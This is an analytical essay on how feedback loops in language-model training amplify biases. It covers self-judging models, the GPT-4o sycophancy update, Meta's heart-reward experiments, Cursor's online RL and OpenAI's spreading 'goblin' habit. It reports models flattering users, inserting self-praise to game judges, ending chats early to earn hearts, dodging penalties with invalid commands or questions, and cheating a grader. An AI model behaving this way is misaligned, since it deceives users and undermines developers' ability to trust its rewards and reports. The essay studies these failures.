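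Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured their rivals' and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of the pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19%, against 42%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual figures are already out of date, but the range shows that not all language models prefer their own answers. *UDA* (2025) also found that, relative to other judges, some models underrated their own answers by as much as 38%, while others overrated theirs by up to 90%.

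Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences for style and length, but it probably doesn't. It averages over many other models' answers, so a judge that both favours and writes long answers will still score its own answers above the baseline. This hardly matters for a feedback loop, because such a judge reinforces its own style whether or not it can identify its own text.

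Using a different model from the same family as the judge may not help either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models as judges of answers about images. When models built on Alibaba's Qwen judged one another, nine of the 12 pairings showed a bias in favour of the model being judged.

In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, the judge's bias does harm when it favours some of the model's own answers over others, for example those with its most typical phrasing. An equal bonus for everything the model wrote would do no harm, because the model wrote all four candidates and their ranking would stay the same. An equal bonus becomes harmful when the candidates include text from people or older models, because the judge then tends to reject the outside material that could keep the model's outputs varied.

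### Scores that rise without better answers

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work during self-refinement, in which a model criticises its answer, rewrites it and keeps the new version if its own score for it is higher. Self-refinement involves no retraining. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, all now old, and described their errors with two statistics. If x_i is the model's score for output i minus the true score, these are

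bias = (1/n) Σ x_i

distance skewness = 1 − Σ |x_i − x_j| / Σ |x_i + x_j|

where the sums in the second formula run over all pairs of outputs. Skewness is 0 if overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 if the model overrates every output by the same amount. It can reveal a lopsided pattern of errors even when the average error is zero.

In translation from four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, both statistics generally grew over ten steps. A human rater supplied the true scores for a sample of 50 Yoruba sentences, on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. The translations became more fluent, but their quality did not measurably improve. In one case, GPT-4 gave a perfect score to its second rewrite, which still had the central facts wrong.

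Part of this growth would occur without any favouritism, because a model that keeps whichever version scores highest will also keep versions it has overrated by chance. Suppose a judge is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and all the candidates are equally good. The best-scoring of four will be overrated by about 5 points on average, and the best of 32 by about 10. Xu and colleagues saw a similar rise when they varied the number of candidates, with LLaMA2-7B's bias going from 8.8 points with one candidate to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. Self-rewarding training also picks the top-scoring candidate, so it may have the same problem.

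Another of their tests is better evidence that a model favors its own style. They took 100 translations by a different system and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini to paraphrase them. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the originals. Quality mostly fell after paraphrasing, yet all three models judged their own versions to be better.

Bias grew somewhat less in larger models. LLaMA2-70B's bias levelled off after the fifth step, while the bias of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions kept rising. Accurate outside feedback had a stronger effect than model size. It lowered the bias, and all three models tested produced better translations. The feedback came from a system with access to a correct translation, and it showed where the models' errors were and how serious they were, but not how to fix them.

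### Retraining the judge along with the policy

A simple case shows how a fixed bias compounds when the judge changes with the policy. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for this kind of training, analyses a model whose score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. If each round measures change from the latest policy and training reaches its optimum, the next policy is

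π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)²

The judge applies the same rule every round, but to its own latest probabilities, so each round squares the odds between two answers. A frozen judge keeps using the first model's probabilities, so each round multiplies the odds by the same factor. The table shows the share of an answer that starts at 60%.

| Round | Judge retrained, policy continues | Judge frozen, policy continues | Judge frozen, policy restarts |
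|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% | 69% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% | 69% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 69% |

Retraining the judge but restarting the policy gives the same figures as the middle column. None of these loops checks whether the favoured answer is right. If the model's likeliest answer is usually correct, accuracy rises, which is one reason self-rewarding can work. But if the correct answer starts at 40%, it falls to 4% after three rounds of the fastest loop.

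Freezing the judge stops its standards from drifting, but the policy can still learn the judge's blind spots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems. The reward was the log probability that a judge would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" With the model as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as when a program checked the answers. Whether the judge was frozen or retrained made little difference in this short run.

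As training of the self-judging model continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two frozen judges from other model families. Averaging the scores of the model itself and three frozen judges smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted. A developer who had stopped after the first few hundred problems would have seen only the success, and Yuan and colleagues' two rounds may also have been too few to show a collapse.

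In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme form of self-preference over more rounds. They gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then ran DPO, always marking the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. When each round continued from the latest model, the traits often grew until they saturated. Automatic coherence scores mostly stayed high, though sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded, in line with Wolf and colleagues' results on restarts.

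Plain imitation rarely amplified the traits that Roe and colleagues had added by fine-tuning. In one set of tests, where models trained on documents written by their predecessors, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the traits. Imitation may weaken an added trait while strengthening an older one, which would reconcile this result with a theorem by Ren and colleagues about models' prior leanings. As *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises it, the theorem shows that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases models began with if they learn approximately as Bayesian reasoners do.

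### Political slant over ten rounds

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, studied a political leaning that GPT-2 already had, using a training loop with no judge. They fine-tuned the model on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of each article, and they trained the next model on those versions. They repeated this for ten rounds and labelled the outputs with a classifier trained on other articles.

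The share of right-leaning articles was 47% before any fine-tuning, 54% after training on the balanced real articles, and 68% by the sixth synthetic round, where it levelled off. The text also became increasingly incoherent. Including 10% real articles in every round largely prevented the decline in coherence and left the right-leaning share at 42% after ten rounds. Keeping all earlier data worked about as well.

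In a second experiment, which started from centrist articles only, mixing in 10% real articles kept the text coherent, but the centrist share of outputs still rose from 73% to 88%. Wang and colleagues conclude that preventing model collapse doesn't necessarily prevent bias from growing. However, the real articles were all centrist, so the outputs were moving towards the reference data. The result mainly shows that reference data can preserve quality while reinforcing whatever slant they contain.

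In the version published in 2025, Wang and colleagues add simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error, which better supports their general claim. They also report that the two problems correlate with changes in different neurons. Of the 9,216 GPT-2 neurons they examined, 3,243 had weights that changed along with the slant and 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality, with 389 in both groups. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 364, so the counts give little sign of a shared mechanism, though correlations cannot establish what causes either problem.

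### Answers that a program can check

A program can check many answers without a model's judgment, by comparing a number with the known result, running code against tests or verifying a proof. The model still writes its own training data, but its habits can't affect which answers are marked correct. In Rentschler and Roberts' comparison run, in which a program rewarded only correct final answers, the model improved about as much as the self-judging one did at first. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes models that gather training data by running code and learning from the results. When a program checks the answers, a correct answer that starts at 40% of the model's outputs can become more common, whereas a judge that rewards familiarity would eliminate it.

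Checking a small part of the data may be enough to maintain accuracy. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout a long training run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They tested only one kind of task, with short numerical answers, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, and part of the reward comes from a judge model. A model trained this way can learn to raise the judge's score by inserting praise of its own prediction. To counter this, the developers based part of the reward on fixed rules. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output was possible, so praise there earned nothing.

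A program cannot grade a story by matching it to a correct answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own grades for stories became more repetitive (its repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6) and inserted stray symbols into sentences. A different design, which compared stories in pairs and ordered the training as a curriculum, lowered the score to 7.5. Better judging can therefore help even without a correct answer to check against, but repetition is only one of the faults a story can have.

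Even in technical answers, automated checks don't cover tone, taste or emphasis. A proof checker accepts a valid proof even if it begins by complimenting the user, and a test suite can't determine which of several accurate warnings deserves the most space. If the model itself judges these qualities, its preferences can compound even if every answer passes the checks.

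## Training on live user reactions at OpenAI and Meta

Users react to tone, taste and emphasis, which automated checks miss. They click a thumb or heart icon, accept a suggestion, or come back the next day. Several companies have used these reactions as rewards in training and published some of the results. These cases are the most direct evidence about feedback loops in deployed models, but the companies chose what to disclose, and most measured success by engagement.

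### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tests many changes to ChatGPT separately and then combines them into one update. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence of a general effect.

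This early assessment did not include the reward weights or any test that removed one change at a time. It therefore supports the claim that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed to the episode, but not the common simplification that the feedback caused it.

Before release, the update did well in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users liked it. The trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should get more of them whether or not its answers have improved.

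*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT. In a trial, users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, selecting among versions by how users responded made users' interests change faster.

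OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

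In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. In its fuller account, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, to give hands-on testers more influence, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when trial results look good. The last two promises matter most here, because they add judgements that don't depend on users' ratings. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but a chatbot can influence both.

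The rollback may not have undone all of the drift. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

Ratings may also amplify a tendency that models already have. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models did not go through repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their own users, so the result doesn't rule out that such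 ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic. It does suggest that much of the sycophancy would remain if the ratings were removed.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so this flattery had little chance to influence further rounds of training, unlike the creature words that later spread through several OpenAI models. The episode shows how quickly a single round of the loop can go wrong, but it is unknown whether further ratings would have corrected the flattery.

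### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a message to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts as a reward in training. Users gave them to only about 0.1% of messages, but the team considered them a good sign of satisfaction. People whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in their second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, so they don't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users.

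The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with real changes in how often users gave hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly for hearts, so the test could not show whether the scores would stay accurate for a model trained to raise them.

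Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts differed.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate with real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
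| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. At the baseline rate, users give about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so the aggressive version received about 280 more per million. The 95% interval for the moderate version's gain runs from just under 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the team assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The aggressive version's 28% rise is much harder to attribute to chance.

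The aggressive version was noticeably less helpful than the baseline. If the scores follow the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

The policy learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. When users typed gibberish or just "ok", the aggressive version wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, turn after turn. Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only in this version. But the moderate version also used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions, so the moderate one had probably begun to hack the reward too.

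Ending conversations early can raise the number of hearts per message without increasing the total number of hearts. If conversations shrink from ten messages to eight and each conversation still earns the same number of hearts, the rate rises by 25%. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a more general problem with live tests: a model can improve its results by changing what users ask next, for example by suggesting easier tasks.

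This experiment also covers one turn of the loop. A reward model retrained on reactions to the new versions might have corrected the goodbyes, since few users would give a heart to a farewell in reply to "hello". It would probably not have corrected the more cheerful tone, which users seem to have liked. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

### What hearts and thumbs leave out

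Meta's reward model learned to treat every message without a heart as a negative example, although a user who doesn't react may still like the message. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) represents a reaction as depending on both whether the user likes the answer and whether she bothers to react. Suppose 80% of people like a recipe and one in 2,000 of those gives it a heart, while 40% like a warm farewell and one in 200 of those gives it a heart. The farewell gets five times as many hearts, even though half as many people like it.

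*CharacterFlywheel*, Nie and colleagues' paper on Meta's social chatbots, reports four biases in signals of this kind. Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can score the type of request instead of the answer. It can also pick up on how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest answer. More data would not remove these biases, because each consistently skews the signal in one direction.

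The team decided that these signals were unsuitable for reinforcement learning. They kept only two, predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation and whether she would give a thumbs-up, as extra scores for ranking answers that might become fine-tuning examples. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators.

*PushGen* (2025) describes a similar decision about a system that writes push notifications for videos. Clicks rise sharply when a notification names a celebrity or gives a specific number, so the developers feared that reinforcement learning on clicks would lead the model to invent such details. They therefore used a reward model only to choose among finished texts.

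Choosing among the model's own answers is safer, but it only slows the feedback loop, because any repeated curation can compound a bias.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's social chatbots went through many more rounds. Users create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more afterwards. They compared each deployed version with the one then in use for a week. In the table, breadth is how regularly users engaged during the week, and depth is how much they engaged, counting only those who engaged at all. The win rate is how often a reward model rated the new version's answers above the old one's, on prompts from users and internal testers. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

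| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52% | 50% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| 12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% | 57% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 56% | 50% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. That count is generous, since breadth fell slightly with version 8 and only four versions clearly raised both measures. Some of the gains also did not come from feedback. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and that feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole update did.

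Version 12 is a case of over-optimisation in a live product. On users' prompts, the reward model strongly preferred version 12's answers, yet real users engaged less. The team then set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They say that later versions followed this rule, but version 14 reached 68% on users' prompts and had the largest rise in breadth of any version. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version, though one failure is too few to establish a rule.

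The series also confirms in a real product that reward models go out of date. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 73% of annotators' choices in that month's batch of existing conversations, but only 56–58% in the next three batches. Each time the team added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to 72–74%. Fresh prompts also helped the policy. In a live test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic achieved 10.6% more depth than one trained on prompts from older versions.

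Several of the team's precautions limit the feedback loop. At least 10% of the conversations selected for training had to be first turns, and no character could supply more than 3%. The team removed near-duplicate prompts and balanced languages and types of use. They discarded pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to judge by these features. They also mixed Llama 3.1's original fine-tuning data into the training set as reference data.

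They also tracked stock phrases in chosen and rejected answers. At one point, "OMG" appeared in about 4% of responses and "mind blown" in about 3%. An automatic filter that reduced such phrases in the training data cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

The team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts. An earlier version of the chatbot had written many of those turns, so a habit can pass to a new model through its prompts even when nobody rewards it. The experiment doesn't rule out that the reward model gave higher scores to a bubbly tone that tends to come with emojis.

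Nie and colleagues call their process self-correcting because faults that appeared in one version usually faded within the next few, but people made the corrections. When emoji use became excessive, for example, the team changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data. The published figures don't fully support this example. The paper's text describes a spike in versions 11 and 12, but its detailed results show fewer answers with emojis in those versions than in the first, and include no figures after version 12.

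This long loop did not visibly degenerate by its own measures, but those mostly concern engagement and show little about variety. The detailed results include the share of formulaic responses for only two of the 15 versions, both from before the launch. Abilities that the training did not target could also decline. The score on a test of basic programming fell from 70% to 56% between versions 8 and 14, although maths scores held up.

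### Coding tools that learn from acceptance

A programmer who accepts or rejects a suggested edit gives a clearer signal than someone who sends a heart. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor uses these choices to train Tab, its autocomplete model. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

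0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had to reject far fewer. The live loop clearly improved the product, but it still has an exposure bias, because users can't accept an edit that Tab has stopped suggesting.

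Composer, Cursor's model for larger tasks, also improved in live tests. The share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. But Jackson and colleagues report that it also learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands and, more subtly, by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of editing. Its editing rate dropped until the team noticed and changed the reward.

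Training on users' heart reactions at Meta halved the number of follow-up questions the model asked, and Cursor's edit-based reward made its model ask too many clarifying questions. Both changes resulted from which moments the reward counted, so the same behaviour can become more or less common for reasons unrelated to whether users find it helpful.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This holds only if someone notices the attempt. Users' reactions did not end either form of cheating, and both continued until engineers changed the training. Cursor tests each version before release, but it releases new versions as often as every five hours, so a gradual change could pass every test and still add up over dozens of releases.

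### Rewarding users' return

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* that variety collapsed in models trained directly on likes, number of turns or session length. The models overfitted to extreme, low-quality patterns or drifted towards the average. The company gives no figures for the size of the effect.

MiniMax now has paid annotators use the live product in place of ordinary users. It discards signals that reward poor text, such as someone continuing to chat because a broken reply is funny. It also stops training when the variety of outputs drops sharply. In its experience, preference training on role-play often overfits by the second pass through the data.

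MiniMax also noticed that long-term users often rejected a new model, even a better one, because their characters no longer sounded the same. Some switched back to the old version. A live test among such users favours the current model's style, so their attachment could help lock in a habit that nobody originally chose. There is little evidence from real products that users grow attached to a model's existing style, and this example concerns particular characters and includes no numbers.

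Work on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, shows that whether users return is a poor measure of whether a chatbot helps them. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, then rewarded a weighted mix of 26 signals, including insight, appreciation and returning. They tested several mixes on simulated users before choosing one. Rewarding only users' agreement with the chatbot produced 95% of the full mix's gain in predicted retention. But under that reward, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the team interpreted as people disclosing less rather than feeling better.

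Another trained version scored very high on predicted retention even though its replies just repeated a filler token. Real users would presumably have left, so the predictor had failed on behaviour unlike anything in its training data. The team caught the problem by reading the conversations.

The deployed version ran for three weeks with about 6,700 users, while a similar number used the old version. The share of users who returned after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more insight and positive emotion and agreed with the chatbot more often, which could reflect either better advice or more flattery.

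## How a verbal habit spread through successive OpenAI models

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit did little harm, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is a rare account by a developer of how an accident in training one model may have carried over to later ones.

### Finding the reward

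After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, and it says the habit may have started earlier.

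The rise was larger with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that creature words were especially common in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. This setting added a system prompt telling the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others.

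A playful prompt could explain some of that, but not why mentions kept growing from model to model. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher. Some retellings misreport this as 76.2% of responses. The figure counts datasets regardless of how much higher those responses scored.

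If the reward neither favoured nor disfavoured the creature words, about half of the datasets would lean each way. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21. If 16 of 21 independent datasets favoured the creature words, a result at least that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The evidence that the reward favoured these words is therefore fairly good, though how strongly it favoured them is unknown.

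It is also unclear why the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave these metaphors high rewards, but has not said whether the scores came from people or from another model. A model's outputs did affect its successor's training data, but users' ratings may have played no part.

### Transfer to conversations without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of all "goblin" mentions came from other conversations. One way a habit can spread is from one prompt to others within the same model. Every personality uses the same weights, so training that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

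OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt, they might triple from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. This would be expected if training had multiplied the word's odds by the same factor regardless of the prompt. But something else in the training could have raised both rates together. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, and OpenAI doesn't report one.

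Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on small models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, partly because of the goblin case. They fine-tuned each model to say "goblin" under one system prompt, then tested it under others. When they trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant", it said "goblin" in 56% of responses under that prompt and in 39% under other prompts. When they also penalised the model for changing the answers it gave without a system prompt, the figures were 61% and 4.5%.

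Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, a habit spread less to other prompts if its training prompt had put the model's internal activations far from their default state. When the goblin habit was trained with a "playful mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, it hardly spread, and its rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

This is weaker evidence against OpenAI's account than it appears, because the two measurements differ. A rise from 0.01% to 0.03% would not show up in a test that counts percentage points, but it would still produce many mentions of goblins across the enormous number of conversations that ChatGPT handles. Zhao and colleagues also taught the word by imitation, whereas OpenAI's models learned it through rewards.

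Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that did use reinforcement learning, in which they trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool. After training, the model cheated in 50% of its responses under the training prompt and in 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. A behaviour that a model learns from rewards under one prompt can therefore spread to other prompts, at least when the tasks stay the same.

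### Reuse as training data for later models

A habit can also spread when developers train a model on responses that an earlier version wrote. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word in more of the responses it generates during training.
4. Developers include some of these responses in the data for supervised fine-tuning.
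5. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

Reused responses can also enter preference data, which gives the habit another way into later training.

The evidence for the fourth step is direct but incomplete. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Some such examples would appear even in a dataset without the habit, since people ask chatbots about fantasy stories and games, but OpenAI does not say how many.

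The main evidence for the fifth step is that GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often in use than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. The Nerdy prompt therefore can't have caused the increase. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have been trained with the same reward. The increase could come from the reused examples, from another round of transfer, or from both. OpenAI would have had to train one version without the examples and another without the reward to separate these causes, and it has published no such comparison.

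In theory, imitation alone tends to keep a word's frequency about the same, which is another reason for caution about this step. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, imitation rarely amplified a trait that they had added. Reuse would make goblins more common only if the reused responses mentioned them more often than the model's ordinary conversations do.

Reusing old responses as training examples could easily make the word more common in a new model. Suppose Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the reused examples, the same share as in ChatGPT, and developers removed the Nerdy prompt before training. The word would then be almost three times as frequent in the examples as in the old model's ordinary conversations. If Nerdy responses made up 10% of the examples, it would be nearly nine times as frequent. In either case, the new model would learn to use the word at the higher rate in ordinary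 conversations. If developers kept the prompt, much of the habit might appear only with that prompt. OpenAI has not said how it selected the responses or whether it removed the prompt.

The two routes may also reinforce each other. Zhao and colleagues first trained models to say "goblin" without any system prompt, then trained them to flatter users under a specific prompt. The flattery spread to other prompts more than it did in models without the goblin training. Without that training, the flattery rate was 20.7 points higher under the training prompt than under other prompts; with it, the gap was 7.4 points. Reused outputs in general training data might likewise make later personality training harder to contain, though nobody has tested this on models of ChatGPT's size.

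### The repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses fell. The drop doesn't show that the model had changed, because mentions would fall by about two thirds with the same weights if the former Nerdy users began to get ordinary responses. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

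These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It became public on GitHub shortly before OpenAI explained it.

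An instruction in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only where the prompt includes it. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for people who want the goblins back. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* describes chat logs that a Google employee posted from agents running on GPT-5.5 in different software. At least one agent had used "goblin" in its messages several times in one day.

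GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, may have improved. The review *Better Call Sol* quotes OpenAI employee Tejal Patwardhan's joke that people weren't discussing "goblinbench" enough as an example of dramatic improvement. The review gives no score, and the joke doesn't show whether any improvement came from the new training data, the removal of the reward or another instruction.

### What studies of "delve" establish about origin

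Outside researchers usually have to work backwards from finished models because they can't search the rewards and training data, as OpenAI could. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts of biomedical papers for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

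They then looked for a cause. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing word frequencies from its original training text. The words also weren't especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on their own vocabulary.

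A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 suggested that the habit came from training after pretraining. The base version predicted abstracts by people and by ChatGPT about equally well, while the chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, predicted ChatGPT's abstracts clearly better. But when 201 people in India compared abstracts, they showed no significant overall preference, and they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

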